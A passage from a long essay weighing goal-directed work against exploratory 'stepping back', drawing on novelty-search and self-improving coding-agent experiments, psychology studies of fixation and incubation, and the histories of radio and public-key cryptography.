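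So undirected search succeeded where the surroundings were strict enough to make novelty hard to achieve. In research, experiments can constrain the search as the maze's walls did, because most ideas fail when tested, and mathematics requires proof. The fields Sarewitz complains about, whose members are judged only by one another's papers, are more like the open ground outside the maze, where it is easy to produce another result slightly different from the last. But the open maze does not support his remedy, because steering towards the goal worked no better there than undirected search.

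The goal also mattered more in the successful runs than the name "novelty search" suggests. Lehman and Stanley measured where robots stopped because the task was to reach a place, and they say experimenters should choose a measure that captures the kinds of behaviour they want to tell apart. If Lehman and Stanley had recorded only how often each robot turned left, variety might have been useless. They also used a program to check whether a robot had reached the exit. Just as a space agency may want a rocket from a student who is only curious about flames, the people who set up the search had a goal even though the robots did not.

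The paper ends by advising that to achieve your highest goals "you must be willing to abandon them". Lehman and Stanley are more careful in the discussion, where they write that readers should not conclude that novelty search is "better", only that a search can use information besides its objective.

### Exploring and exploiting

Most later work mixes the two approaches, usually called *exploitation* (building on the best option found so far) and *exploration* (trying others to learn about them). Lehman and Stanley already saw a reason to mix them, because novelty search does not tend to refine a solution once it finds one. They report that when Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment, rewarding novelty alone found solutions fastest, while rewarding both novelty and the objective found more exact ones. They also proposed rewarding novelty only among candidates that meet some minimum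 standard, which would limit the search in problems that have no built-in bounds.

Another method, MAP-Elites, sorts solutions into types and keeps the best of each type, so a mediocre solution survives if it is the best of an unusual kind. Several recent programs that use language models to write and improve code keep archives like this. According to *CodeEvolve* (2025), the MAP-Elites archive was one of the key factors in that system's best results. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) compared ways of choosing which earlier program to alter next. When the best program so far was always chosen, results were strong early and then levelled off. Giving weaker programs some chance of being chosen, especially those with few descendants, kept producing improvements. Always starting again from the original program did worst.

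The best-known experiment of this kind, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), starts with a single coding agent, a program that uses a language model to repair software. The agent rewrites its own code to make a new agent, which goes into an archive if it can still edit code. The system then picks the next parent from the archive at random, giving each agent a weight of *s*/(1 + *c*), where *c* is the number of working offspring it already has and *s* rises steeply with its test score. For example, an agent that solves 50% of the test problems and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.10, while one that solves 40% and has none gets 0.27, so the weaker agent is more likely to be chosen.

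After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, up from 20% at the start. On a second test, Polyglot, the score rose from 14% to 38%. When the team removed the archive, so that each new working agent replaced the one before, the best scores were only 23% on SWE-bench and 14% on Polyglot. In the full SWE-bench run, the best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their parents, and a search that always built on the best agent would have passed over both.

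The drop from 50% to 23% is weaker evidence for stepping stones than it appears, because removing the archive also removed all selection by score. As He (2026) points out in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, a new agent in the version without an archive replaced its parent even if it was worse. In He's simulation of the runs, random changes did no good on average, yet the full system still reached a median best score of 51%, and the version without an archive reached 24%. The simulation's settings came from the same runs, so the match shows only that selecting the best results of random changes could have been enough to produce the original scores.

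The logs also contain a small test of work aimed at a specific problem. Before most changes, the system showed a language model the agent's record on one failed task, and the model proposed an improvement. In 145 such changes, the new agent solved that task 8.3% of the time and the other tasks its parent had failed 11.6% of the time. The designers had asked for general improvements, but He could not detect any influence of the particular failure on the change.

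A fairer test of stepping stones is a version that kept the archive and the scores but always altered the top scorer. It reached 39.7% on SWE-bench and 30% on Polyglot, about ten and eight points below the full system. Luck might explain the first gap, since 90% of the simulated runs of the full system ended between 37% and 65%. Luck is less likely to explain the second, because three real runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% and differed little. Exploration probably helped, but by much less than the gap in the headline comparison. It also cost more, at about $22,000 for the full SWE-bench run against $10,000 for the run without an archive.

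The comparison for a successor system has the same flaw. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports five runs of each version on two new tasks, predicting which papers a conference had accepted and designing rewards to train a robot. With an archive, the median scores were 0.710 and 0.372. Without one, they were 0.0 and 0.116, but again each new agent replaced the last regardless of its score. The 0.0 is also less striking than it looks, since the starting agent scored zero on the first task only because its answers weren't in the required format.

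A simpler method can do about as well as an elaborate archive. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, gave a language model a random handful of earlier programs that had run without error, whatever their scores, and asked for new ones. On the same $20 budget, this matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of nine mathematical problems. Restating one problem mattered more than the choice of method. Searching within its usual formulation had improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers restated the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, every method they tried reached 0.3482. The researchers had stepped back from the search, but they did so to get a better bound on the same problem.

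Exploration wastes effort even when it works. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of these agents, each 100 rounds long. The best program was typically only four to six changes from the starting one, and most of the effort had gone into branches that contributed nothing to it. About 30% of the lines of code the agents added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

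### How much time is left

Since exploration pays late and costs early, its value depends on the time horizon. A calculation with invented numbers makes the dependence explicit. Suppose a team's tools at hand yield 1 unit of progress a year and *T* years remain, so that staying with the problem yields *T* units. Stepping back costs *k* years in which the team produces nothing. With probability *p* it finds a tool that multiplies its later rate by *m*, and otherwise it goes back to work at the old rate. Its average rate afterwards is (1 − *p*) + *pm*, which is the same as 1 + *p*(*m* − 1). Stepping back pays on average when

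(*T* − *k*)(1 + *p*(*m* − 1)) > *T*

Suppose stepping back takes five years and has a 20% chance of producing a tool that makes work four times as fast. The team would then work at an average of 1.6 times its original speed after those five years. If it has *T* years in total and originally does one unit of work per year, stepping back yields more on average when 1.6(*T* − 5) exceeds *T*, which happens when *T* is more than 13.3 years. A team with seven years left, roughly what NASA had in 1962, would complete 7 units by working directly on the goal and an average of 3.2 by stepping back. A team with 30 years would complete 30 units by working directly and an average of 40 by stepping back. The break-even point depends heavily on the chance of finding the tool, which nobody knows well. If that chance is 10%, the break-even point rises to 21.7 years.

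With 20 years left, leaving yields 24 units on average, compared with 20 for staying. But four out of five teams that leave will end up with 15, and the fifth with 60.

All this assumes that the tools at hand work. If they cannot solve the problem at all, staying yields nothing however long the team keeps at it. Any chance of a new tool is then better than none, provided that more than *k* years remain. In practice a team will be unsure. Let *q* be the probability that its present tools are useless, and suppose that the new tool, if found, yields *m* units a year in either case. Staying yields (1 − *q*)*T* on average, and stepping back yields (*T* − *k*)[(1 − *q*)(1 − *p*) + *pm*]. With the other numbers as before, the break-even points are:

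| Chance that the tools at hand are useless | Stepping back pays if more than this many years remain |
|---|---|
| 0% | 13.3 |
| 50% | 8.6 |
| 90% | 5.6 |
| 100% | 5.0 |

A team that doubts its tools has a good reason to leave sooner, but if it has four years left, even being certain that the tools are useless does not help.

The calculation changes much more if teams share what they find. Suppose 100 teams have seven years each and already have working tools. If they all stay, they produce 700 units. If one team leaves for five years to look for a better tool, the group loses 5 units. If that team finds the tool, all 100 teams can work four times as fast for the last two years, which adds 600 units. A 20% chance of 600 units is worth 120 on average, far more than the 5 lost, so sending one team away is an excellent bet for the group, though leaving was a bad bet for a team on its own with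 the same seven years. This difference between the group and the single team is the gap between the budget claim and the advice claim, and its size here depends on the tool being easy to pass on.

### Scientists on a landscape

In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009), the philosophers of science Weisberg and Muldoon modelled what happens when researchers can learn from one another. Their simulated scientists explore a landscape they do not know in advance. Each point represents an approach to a research topic, and its height represents how significant that approach's results would be. Some scientists ignore everyone else. *Followers* lean towards approaches that others have already tried, and *mavericks* avoid them.

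In Weisberg and Muldoon's simulations, groups of only followers did worse than scientists who ignored one another. In mixed groups, the mavericks helped the followers find more. The two philosophers concluded that a mix of mavericks and followers is ideal in many fields.

This conclusion, which is attractive to anyone who wants a society to support some detached inquiry, did not hold up well. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, identified errors behind it and argued that the model gave no good reason for scientists to divide their labour this way. They also found that deliberately looking for novel approaches need not be the best strategy. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, noticed that the original model, taken literally, suggests that everyone should be a maverick. She attributed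 this to implausible modelling choices and built another landscape on which a mixture does help, though with a restriction.

*Better than Best* describes a later model in which scientists can switch to any approach that is better than their own, not only the best one they know of. A group whose members are all in touch and settle for "better" can outperform a group with very few connections whose members insist on "best". The first group is also more likely to keep working on approaches that are not yet the best but may become so with more work.

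All these philosophers started from much the same picture but reached different advice because they gave the scientists in their models different rules. This limits what any such model can establish about real research. A model can refute a sweeping claim. The hard maze shows that aiming at a goal is not always the best way to reach it, and the open maze shows that ignoring the goal does not reliably help. A model can also reveal an unnoticed assumption, as Lehman and Stanley's did when they removed two walls. But a cancer researcher cannot learn from a model whether her own problem has dead ends close to the goal, which she would need to know before she could use the result.

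She would also need to know how much time and money each trial would take. Novelty search needed 35,109 trials on average to solve the hard maze, and each took a few moments of computing. The F-1 engineers ran about 2,000 full-scale firings under Project First. But engineers choose their changes to an injector deliberately, and they can rule out most bad designs from a drawing without firing an engine. The number of trials a maze robot needs is therefore a poor guide to how long people would take.

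## Experiments on how goals and known solutions narrow thinking

Unlike a robot in a maze, a person starts with habits and can choose what to look at. Since the 1920s, psychologists have studied how these habits and choices affect what people find. They give some people a known solution or a fixed target and withhold it from others. Their experiments test two premises of the argument for stepping back: that a problem determines what counts as relevant, and that people build solutions from the tools they already have.

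### The water jars

The psychologist Abraham Luchins published the standard experiment in 1942. In a typical problem, people had to measure exactly 100 units of water using three unmarked jars, A, B and C, which held 21, 127 and 3 units. The solution is to fill B, then pour from it into A once and into C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100, or B − A − 2C. After people had solved several problems this way, Luchins gave them jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and asked for 20. The practised rule still works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but filling A and pouring 3 units into C is much simpler.

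Luchins called this habit of reusing a practised rule *Einstellung*, a German word for a mental set. It is one form of *fixation*, the tendency of a known solution or a familiar use of an object to block a better one. Shulman's *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1951) reports that one group of college freshmen used the long rule in 77% of their answers to the first two problems of this kind. People who had not practised the rule found the short way immediately. When Luchins told people "Don't be blind", more than half of them found the short way, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022). Some still missed it, despite a hint that researchers with real problems do not usually get.

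Luchins believed that one practice problem did as much harm as many, but he gave no systematic evidence. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, tested this by giving 81 American students between 0 and 40 practice problems. Every student then attempted two problems that could be solved by either the practiced method or a shorter one, one that only the shorter method could solve, and two more that either could solve.

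| Number of practice problems | None | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the short method on both of the first two | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Solved the one where the long rule fails | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Used the short method on both of the last two | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

A single practice problem had a large effect, and more practice made people faster but more rigid. Fewer than half of those who had practised 40 times could solve the problem where their rule failed. The groups that practised averaged only 12 people, so each group's percentage is rough, but the decline across groups is too steep to be luck.

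Students were more likely to use the short method after they had met a problem that the long rule couldn't solve. Across all the groups, 30% used the short method on both of the first two problems, before that failure, and 54% used it on both of the last two, after it. The failure helped least among the students who had practised most. Dewey's example of the household pump is similar, in that somebody looked again only after a practical failure.

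Reusing a rule that works may be sensible. Shulman noted that the long method takes only a few seconds, and that looking for a shorter one would probably take longer. In *Rule-Governed Performance and Sensitivity to Contingencies*, some people were told that one formula would solve every problem. They stuck to it because it was fast and convenient, and because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. But neither motive explains why students would fail to solve a problem on which their rule no longer worked.

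Shulman also tested a case in which following the habit meant walking farther. He let ten hungry rats learn a short path to food, then used a harness to make them take a long zigzag path about fifty times. After he took the harness off, they chose the long path far more often than they had at first.

Luchins and his wife Edith later used real jars and real liquid, hoping people would look at each problem afresh, but were disappointed. Vallée-Tourangeau, Euden and Hearn had more success with real jars in *Einstellung defused*, so it is still unclear how much the setting matters.

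### Familiar uses and familiar moves

The German psychologist Karl Duncker found that people can overlook new uses for familiar objects, just as they can overlook new methods. In his candle problem, a person gets a candle, a book of matches and a box of drawing pins, and has to fix the candle to a wall so that wax does not drip on the table below. The best solution is to empty the box, pin it to the wall and stand the candle in it. People find this much harder if the box is full of pins when they start. In Duncker's small comparison, all seven people who began with empty boxes succeeded, but only three of the seven who began with full ones did. Five-year-olds show no sign of this fixation, but seven-year-olds do, apparently because the older children have learned what things are for.

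In both the candle problem and the water jar problems, people have everything they need in front of them. The experiments therefore help explain cases like Bacon's example of printing, which required nothing obscure. They are much less useful for explaining how someone arrives at a concept that nobody has yet, such as nuclear fission in 1930.

Experts are prone to fixation even in their own field. In a chess experiment described in Scientific American, researchers showed master players a position with two ways to force checkmate, a well-known five-move sequence called smothered mate and a three-move alternative, and asked for the fastest win. Players who had spotted the smothered mate seemed unable to see the shorter solution. They had the skill to find it, since they did so when the researchers showed them a nearly identical board with one bishop moved so that the smothered mate no longer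 worked.

In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) recorded where expert chess players looked. Players who had found one solution said they were searching for a better one, but their eyes kept returning to the parts of the board relevant to the first. In a later summary, *The mechanism of the Einstellung (set) effect* (2010), they add that this bias lets people respond quickly in familiar situations, which is presumably why they have it. If researchers are like these players, asking them whether they have considered alternatives will not reveal much, because they will sincerely say yes.

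Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, also tracked players' eyes and reached the same explanation of the effect. But they included positions in which the familiar move was a blunder, and all the experts and most of the novices avoided it. A known solution seems to block better ones mainly when it is good enough to use, so a team with a mediocre solution is probably more at risk of fixation than one whose engines keep blowing up. The second team may still be fixated on a type of solution, but this is hard to judge from outside. For example, the F-1 engineers spent a long time testing variants of one injector, which looks like fixation, but one of those variants worked.

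Ordinary students' eye movements are much like the experts'. For *Differences in the distribution of attention to trained procedure*, researchers in Nagoya gave 60 undergraduates a version of the jar problem with five jars. In one problem, the jars held 65, 63, 79, 24 and 41 units, and the target was 14. The trained method gives 79 − 24 − 41, but 79 − 65 also works. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* reports that, in recent studies of this kind, people who never switch to the better method keep their attention on the parts of the old one.

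The people in these experiments all worked alone, whereas members of a scientific field can tell one another what they find. Crooks and McNeil's most practised students had about a 7% chance of using the short method from the start. If 20 such people worked independently, the chance that at least one would use it is 1 − 0.93²⁰, or about 77%, and that person could show the rest. A field may therefore be much less fixated than its members. But its members read the same textbooks and learned the same methods from the same teachers, so they are probably less independent than this calculation assumes, and 77% may be too high.

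### Engineers and examples

Design problems are closer to real research because they have no single right answer. In 1991, David Jansson and Steven Smith introduced the term *design fixation* for designers' tendency to reuse features of an example they have seen. They asked engineering students to sketch designs for things like a spill-proof coffee cup, and showed half of them a sample design with deliberate faults. The students who saw the sample included more of its features in their own designs, even some that the instructions prohibited, such as a straw in the coffee cup. Professional engineers also copied flawed examples.

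In a study published in 2010, Julie Linsey and colleagues asked people who taught engineering design to invent a machine for shelling peanuts in places without electricity. Those who saw a poor example came up with fewer ideas and reused more of the example's features, and like the chess players, they were largely unaware of it. Another group, which also saw analogies and other ways of describing the task, was less fixated on the example. These designers kept working on the same problem but restated it, which also helped most in one of the mathematical searches by Gideoni and colleagues.

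Examples can also help. Ut Na Sio, Kenneth Kotovsky and Jonathan Cagan combined the results of many such experiments in 2015 and found that examples made designers explore fewer kinds of solution but could make their designs more original, especially when they saw only a few unusual ones. An engineer who refused to look at earlier injectors would avoid fixating on them but would also repeat their mistakes.

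### A target to hit or a system to understand

Psychologists have tested the effects of being bound to a goal separately from those of being stuck on a known solution. In 1982, John Sweller and Marvin Levine had people trace mazes with a finger without seeing them. Some people knew where the exit was and others did not. The correct route followed a simple pattern, which could require moves away from the exit. People who knew where the exit was kept trying to get closer to it and learned less about the pattern than people who didn't know its location.

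Sweller and two other colleagues found something similar with arithmetic that year. Students had to turn one number into another using only two operations, multiplying by 3 and subtracting 69. To get from 31 to 3, for example, one goes 31, 93, 24, 72, 3. The solution to every problem was to alternate the two operations. Most students solved the problems easily, with a computer doing the sums, but very few had noticed the alternation by the end, even though it would have made each new problem trivial.

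Sweller's explanation is that people have little mental capacity to spare. A person with a target tends to use *means-ends analysis*, repeatedly choosing moves that reduce the gap between the present position and the goal. She has to keep in mind the position, the goal, the gap and the available moves, which leaves little attention for what her successful moves have in common. Without a target there is no gap to reduce, so she can watch what each move does. *Instructional compensation for age-related cognitive declines* (2001) offers some support from mazes. Its 40 young adults did better than its 40 older ones in every condition, but the difference was much smaller when nobody had a specific goal, as one would expect if pursuing a goal uses up capacity and older people have less of it.

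In 1996, Regina Vollmeyer, Bruce Burns and Keith Holyoak made the comparison with a more complicated system, a computer simulation of a tank of sea creatures. People could change four inputs, such as temperature and salt, and see how the numbers of four species responded. One group got target numbers for the species from the start, and the other was free to explore. Later both groups had to reach those targets, and then a new set neither had seen.

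The explorers learned more about which inputs affected which species. This gave them no clear advantage on the original targets over people who had aimed at those targets all along, but they did better on new targets. The harm from a fixed goal appeared almost entirely on the next problem, which was also von Braun's complaint about testing rocket engines. An agency that will build many engines should care about that harm, though a team that has to deliver only one may reasonably ignore it.

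Vollmeyer, Burns and Holyoak did not think that limited capacity fully explained the effect. They proposed that people with a target search among states of the tank for the one they want, while people without one search among hypotheses about how the tank works. Burns and Vollmeyer (2002), in *Goal specificity effects on hypothesis testing in problem solving*, replicated the effect and, by having people think aloud, linked it to how much people tested hypotheses. *Observation Can Be as Effective as Action in Problem Solving* reports a further replication, in which people without a specific goal were more accurate even if they had only watched the system instead of operating it. The two explanations lead to different advice. If the problem is capacity, the researcher needs less to keep track of, and a notebook or a computer might be enough. If the problem is the kind of question people ask,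 she could keep her target and set aside some trials for testing hypotheses.

On either account, the explorers were studying the same tank they would later have to control, and an experimenter had chosen it for them. Because they gave up only the target and still studied that system, the result is good evidence for Stokes's use-inspired basic research, or for asking a foundational question about a system that matters. These experiments didn't test detached inquiry, since no one in them studied a subject unrelated to the tank.

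Exploring without a specific goal can also leave some people worse off. In *When the goal gets in the way*, Pretz and Zimmerman had people predict which way a balance would tip with different weights at different distances from the pivot. Some of those with no specific goal worked out the rule. But among people who did not work it out, those with a specific goal were faster and more accurate on the hard problems. This comparison may make exploration look worse than it was, because it leaves out the explorers who found the rule, and they may have been the ablest. Still, someone deciding whether to explore cannot know in advance whether she will find the rule.

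*Goal Specificity and Learning*, a 1998 review, found other evidence that specific goals can help. It discusses research showing that people may learn well with specific or nonspecific goals, which suggests that much depends on whether the goal directs attention to the principle they need to learn. Researchers have repeatedly failed to replicate findings from Sweller's wider theory of mental capacity, *cognitive load theory*. He argues that this happened because the theory was not detailed enough, and he has expanded it in response. He may well be right, but each added detail also makes it harder to say in advance which experiments would count against the theory.

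Teachers have applied this idea. Hidayah, Retnowati and Ng (2025) describe "goal-free" geometry problems, which leave out the final question to discourage students from working backwards from it. A teacher might ask students to find every angle they can instead of one particular angle. This suits schools, where students do exercises to learn something for later and nobody needs the answer itself.

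### Putting a problem aside

The most direct laboratory test of the advice claim is research on *incubation*, setting a problem aside and coming back to it. In a typical experiment, everyone works on a puzzle for the same total time, but some people take a break in the middle. Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, combined 117 such studies, only some of which had found an effect, and found that breaks helped overall. The average benefit was about 0.3 standard deviations, so a typical person who took a break would do better than about 62% of those who worked straight through.

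The benefit was larger for *divergent thinking*, which means thinking of many different answers, such as uses for a brick. The effect was about 0.65 standard deviations, which would put the typical person who took a break ahead of about 74% of people who took no break. Breaks helped less with word puzzles and visual puzzles that had one right answer. They helped more when people had worked on the problem for longer beforehand, and when people spent the break on something undemanding rather than on something difficult or nothing at all.

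These details give little support to detached inquiry. A scientist who leaves a practical problem for a fundamental one takes up demanding work, and this evidence suggests that an easy task, such as washing the dishes, would help her more. The finding about preparation also suggests that a break helps people more when they have already struggled with a problem for a while than when they leave it early.

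Comparing people after equal working time also favors the break, because someone who works for twenty minutes with a ten-minute break finishes ten minutes later than someone who works for twenty minutes without stopping. An experimenter can ignore this delay, but a team with a deadline loses that time unless it has other work to do. Most of the breaks in these experiments lasted minutes, so their benefits are no reason to expect that a break of ten years would help.

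Breaks may work because people forget their bad ideas. In 1991 Steven Smith and Steven Blankenship gave people three words and asked for a fourth that goes with all of them. They also showed some people misleading words. A break mainly helped those who had seen the misleading words. If breaks usually work this way, they reduce fixation without supplying new knowledge, and they will not help someone whose problem needs a tool that nobody has.

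### Working against the clock

Time pressure makes fixation worse. Shulman reports that Luchins's subjects clung more to the long rule when he hurried them, even though the short one would have saved them time. The psychologist Milton Rokeach varied how long people could look at a water-jar problem before they wrote down an answer, and found that the less time they had, the more rigid their answers were. In several experiments from 1950, threats to people's self-esteem had much the same effect. In one, by Robert Harris, stressed people were no quicker than others to adopt the long rule, but they took longer to give it up after it stopped working.

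In his 1962 version of the candle problem, Sam Glucksberg offered some people money for being fast. The offer helped when the box was empty at the start, which made its use fairly obvious. People offered money took an average of 3.7 minutes, compared with 5.0 for people without the offer. But when the box was full of pins and its use was easier to overlook, the offer slowed people down, to 11.1 minutes compared with 7.4. Often nobody knows which kind of problem a team has, so a manager can't tell whether more pressure will help.

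Workplace evidence covers longer periods but is harder to interpret. Teresa Amabile, Constance Hadley and Steven Kramer collected more than 9,000 daily diary entries from 177 employees on project teams at seven American companies. They reported in 2002 that people were 45% less likely to think creatively on the days they felt the most extreme time pressure. But the study did not assign pressure at random, and a project in trouble might well produce both more pressure and fewer good ideas. Markus Baer and Greg Oldham (2006) found that creativity was highest under moderate pressure, though only among employees who were open to new experiences and had support for creative work from the people around them.

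Amabile and her colleagues also found that people were creative on some days of great pressure. On those days they could usually concentrate on one task without interruption, and they believed the urgency was real. The researchers give the example of the Apollo 13 flight in 1970, when an explosion left three astronauts with a failing air supply. Engineers on the ground had a day or two to work out how to make a filter from materials already aboard, and they succeeded with plastic bags, cardboard and tape.

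## Six historical cases and where the decisive tool came from

The Apollo 13 engineers already had every part they needed. Histories of inventions can show where a tool comes from when nobody has made it yet. The same four questions apply to each history. What was the pressing problem? What tools did people already have? What was missing? Did the people who made the missing piece have a use in mind?

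Defenders of detached inquiry often cite radio and public-key cryptography, while their critics cite the steam engine and the search for longitude at sea. The transistor and modern neural networks are harder to assign to either side.

### Radio

In 1890 a ship out of sight of land could not send a message ashore, and in fog its crew might not see a lighthouse until it was too late. Telegraph engineers had excellent equipment, but it needed wires. William Preece, the chief electrician of the British Post Office, spent years trying to signal without them. He mostly used induction, in which a changing current in one wire produces a current in another some distance away. According to *Syntony and Spark* (Aitken, 1976), it was becoming clear by the mid-1890s that induction had no future.

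Preece lacked a signal that would travel far from the wire that made it. The Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell had predicted electromagnetic waves in the 1860s, and Heinrich Hertz produced them in Karlsruhe in 1887 and 1888. Hertz made sparks jump a gap in a straight wire and detected the waves with a loop of wire, where a strong wave caused a second spark across a tiny gap. When he bounced the waves off a metal sheet, they formed a stationary pattern of strong and weak places, with each weak place half a wavelength from the next. In one experiment that distance was 4.8 metres, so the wavelength was 9.6 metres. He calculated that his transmitter oscillated 35.7 million times a second, and multiplying this by the wavelength gives a speed of about 342 million metres per second, 14% more than the speed of light. The figure was rough, but Hertz mainly wanted to know whether the speed was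 finite, because most German physicists believed that electric forces acted instantly at any distance.

Hertz had no practical use in mind. Mulligan (1989), in *Heinrich Hertz and the Development of Physics*, traces his interest to a prize problem that his teacher Hermann von Helmholtz set in 1879, and says he cared only about fundamental physics. The Christian Science Monitor repeats a story, possibly apocryphal, that he told his students the waves were "of no use whatsoever". Aitken shows that other writers have misread a December 1889 letter from Hertz to an engineer named Huber as a dismissal of wireless communication. Huber had apparently asked about sending audible sound by electromagnetic waves, and Hertz replied, correctly, that waves of such low frequency would be some 300 kilometres long and need a mirror the size of a continent. He was not discussing signals at the frequencies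 he used himself. His scientific papers, which never mention communication, are better evidence of his motives.

Maxwell was more involved in practical affairs than the popular story suggests. The historian Bruce Hunt connects his theory to undersea telegraph cables, in which a sharp pulse arrived late and smeared out. The delay grew with the square of the length, so a cable ten times as long had a hundred times the delay. In *To Rule the Waves*, Hunt argues that this problem forced British scientists to study how electrical effects travel through the space around a wire. In 1862 Maxwell joined a committee on electrical standards that existed largely to serve the cable industry (Hunt 2020, *The Ohm, the Speed of Light, and Maxwell's Theory*). The work led him to state his theory in terms of quantities he could measure. Hunt writes that the British did field theory "because they had submarine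 cables", and that the Germans, French and Americans did not because they had none.

That is probably too strong, since Michael Faraday proposed the basic ideas in the 1830s, before there were any such cables, and a German confirmed the theory. But cables do seem to have given the theory much of its early audience and some of its form. Maxwell partly had a use in mind, but it was a different one, and nobody improving cables was trying to replace them.

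Hertz published his results in 1888, yet Preece never thought of using the new waves, according to Hong's *Wireless* (2001). The physicists who did know the waves well were misled by thinking of them as a kind of light, so the use they imagined was usually a lighthouse whose beam could pierce fog. George FitzGerald, a physicist in Dublin, had also calculated that a circuit radiates 16 times as much energy when the wavelength is halved. His formula applied only to closed circuits, but physicists often ignored that restriction and tried to make their waves shorter. In 1894 Oliver Lodge, the leading British experimenter on these waves, estimated that they could be detected at half a mile at most.

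Guglielmo Marconi was 20 that summer when he read an obituary of Hertz and decided to try using the waves for telegraphy. He used parts that other people had invented. His detector was a *coherer*, a glass tube of metal filings that begins to conduct when a wave arrives and must be tapped before it can detect another. He tried 300 to 400 kinds of filings, built an electric hammer to do the tapping, and took a relay and a Morse printer from ordinary telegraphy. In August 1895 his signals reached about 150 feet outdoors. An extra coil in the receiver increased this to an eighth of a mile, and larger metal plates to half a mile. He then connected one side of the transmitter and one side of the receiver to the ground, which extended the range to a mile and eventually two, over hills.

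Hong thinks Marconi took this last idea from cable telegraphy, in which current returns through the earth. Geddes (1974) says in *Guglielmo Marconi* that Marconi happened to set one metal plate on the ground while holding the other in the air, and was surprised at how much stronger the signal became. Either way, he was not following the physicists' advice, because earthing the aerial made the waves much longer.

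Others were close behind Marconi. In February 1896 Ernest Rutherford, then a research student at Cambridge, detected waves at half a mile. He had written home that an effect at ten miles might make him a good deal of money, but he soon turned to X-rays. By that August, Captain Henry Jackson of the Royal Navy was sending Morse signals about 100 yards. So someone else would probably have built a working wireless telegraph within a few years, although Aitken argues that making it an industry also took Marconi's eye for a market.

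Hertz also had a rival, Lodge, who found waves running along wires at almost the same time, in experiments connected with lightning conductors. But Lodge had wanted to produce Maxwell's waves since he was a student, so without Hertz the discovery would most likely still have come from a physicist testing a theory. Radio is a good case for the existence claim because the people with the practical problem were working on something else and ignored the answer for years after it was published.

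The radio case supports Flexner's argument less well, since he gave Marconi almost no credit. It also shows how long a theory can take to yield a practical tool. Maxwell published his theory in 1865, and Marconi's company won its first large contracts in 1901, so a shipowner who wanted help in 1865 would have waited 36 years.

By then the influence ran both ways. In his Nobel lecture, *Wireless telegraphic communication*, Marconi (1909) said that the discoveries about long-distance waves and the practical applications had been largely "the results of one another". After he sent a signal across the Atlantic in 1901, for example, physicists had to explain how it had followed the curve of the Earth. Two soon proposed that an electrically conducting layer high in the atmosphere sends the waves back down.

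### Public-key cryptography

In conventional cryptography, the sender and recipient of a message need the same secret key, which has to be delivered beforehand by a safe route, such as a trusted courier. This was workable for armies but not for a public network, because *n* people who all want to write to one another in private need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 keys. A thousand people need 499,500 keys, and a million need about 500 billion.

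Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, the two Americans who did most to solve the problem, came to it for practical and political reasons. Van Oorschot reports in *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society* that Diffie learned in 1970 of a colleague's interest in "buying and selling through home terminals", and wondered what could replace a signature on paper. He also distrusted central authority and disliked any system in which a government office issued the keys. In 1973 the American government asked for proposals for a public encryption standard. Diffie suspected that it would approve only a code it could break, and began to think about codes with a hidden *trapdoor*, a secret that makes an otherwise impractical calculation easy. According to *Communications of the ACM*, colleagues warned the pair against working on cryptography because the government dominated the field.

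In May 1975 Diffie thought of giving each person two keys. Anyone can look up the public key and use it to lock a message, but only the owner has the private key that unlocks it. Diffie and Hellman could describe this system but did not know how to build it. A year later Hellman found a way for two people to agree on a shared secret over an open line. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Len Adleman invented a full public-key system, RSA, in April 1977.

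RSA uses number theory, the study of whole numbers. Suppose Alice chooses the primes 3 and 11, multiplies them to get 33, and publishes 33 together with the exponent 3. To send her the number 4, Bob computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends her the remainder, 31. Alice raises 31 to the 7th power, divides by 33, and gets the remainder 4. She chose 7 because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. An eavesdropper could find the 7 in the same way, but only after working out which primes multiply to 33. Finding the primes is easy here but impractical for ordinary computers when each prime has hundreds of digits.

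The Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler published the theorem behind this calculation in the 1760s, with no thought of secret messages. In 1940 the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had yet found a warlike purpose for number theory, or was likely to for many years. Hardy was looking for comfort early in a world war and hoped that the remoteness of his subject would keep it clean, though people often quote the remark as a boast about uselessness that history refuted. His prediction about number theory held for more than thirty years. But he was wrong to say that real mathematics had no effect on war, since the Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski had used the theory of permutations to attack the German Enigma cipher in 1932.

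British intelligence had found the same methods earlier and kept them secret. By 1970 James Ellis, at the signals agency GCHQ, had worked out that encryption without a shared key was possible in principle, but had no practical method. In 1973 colleagues described the idea to Clifford Cocks, a new recruit who had studied number theory. Asecuritysite's *So who invented public key encryption?* (2019) says that Cocks went home, thought about it, and came back with what is now called RSA. Malcolm Williamson, another colleague, then found the key exchange method that Hellman later rediscovered. As late as July 1976, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, Ellis wrote in a classified paper that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make their scheme work.

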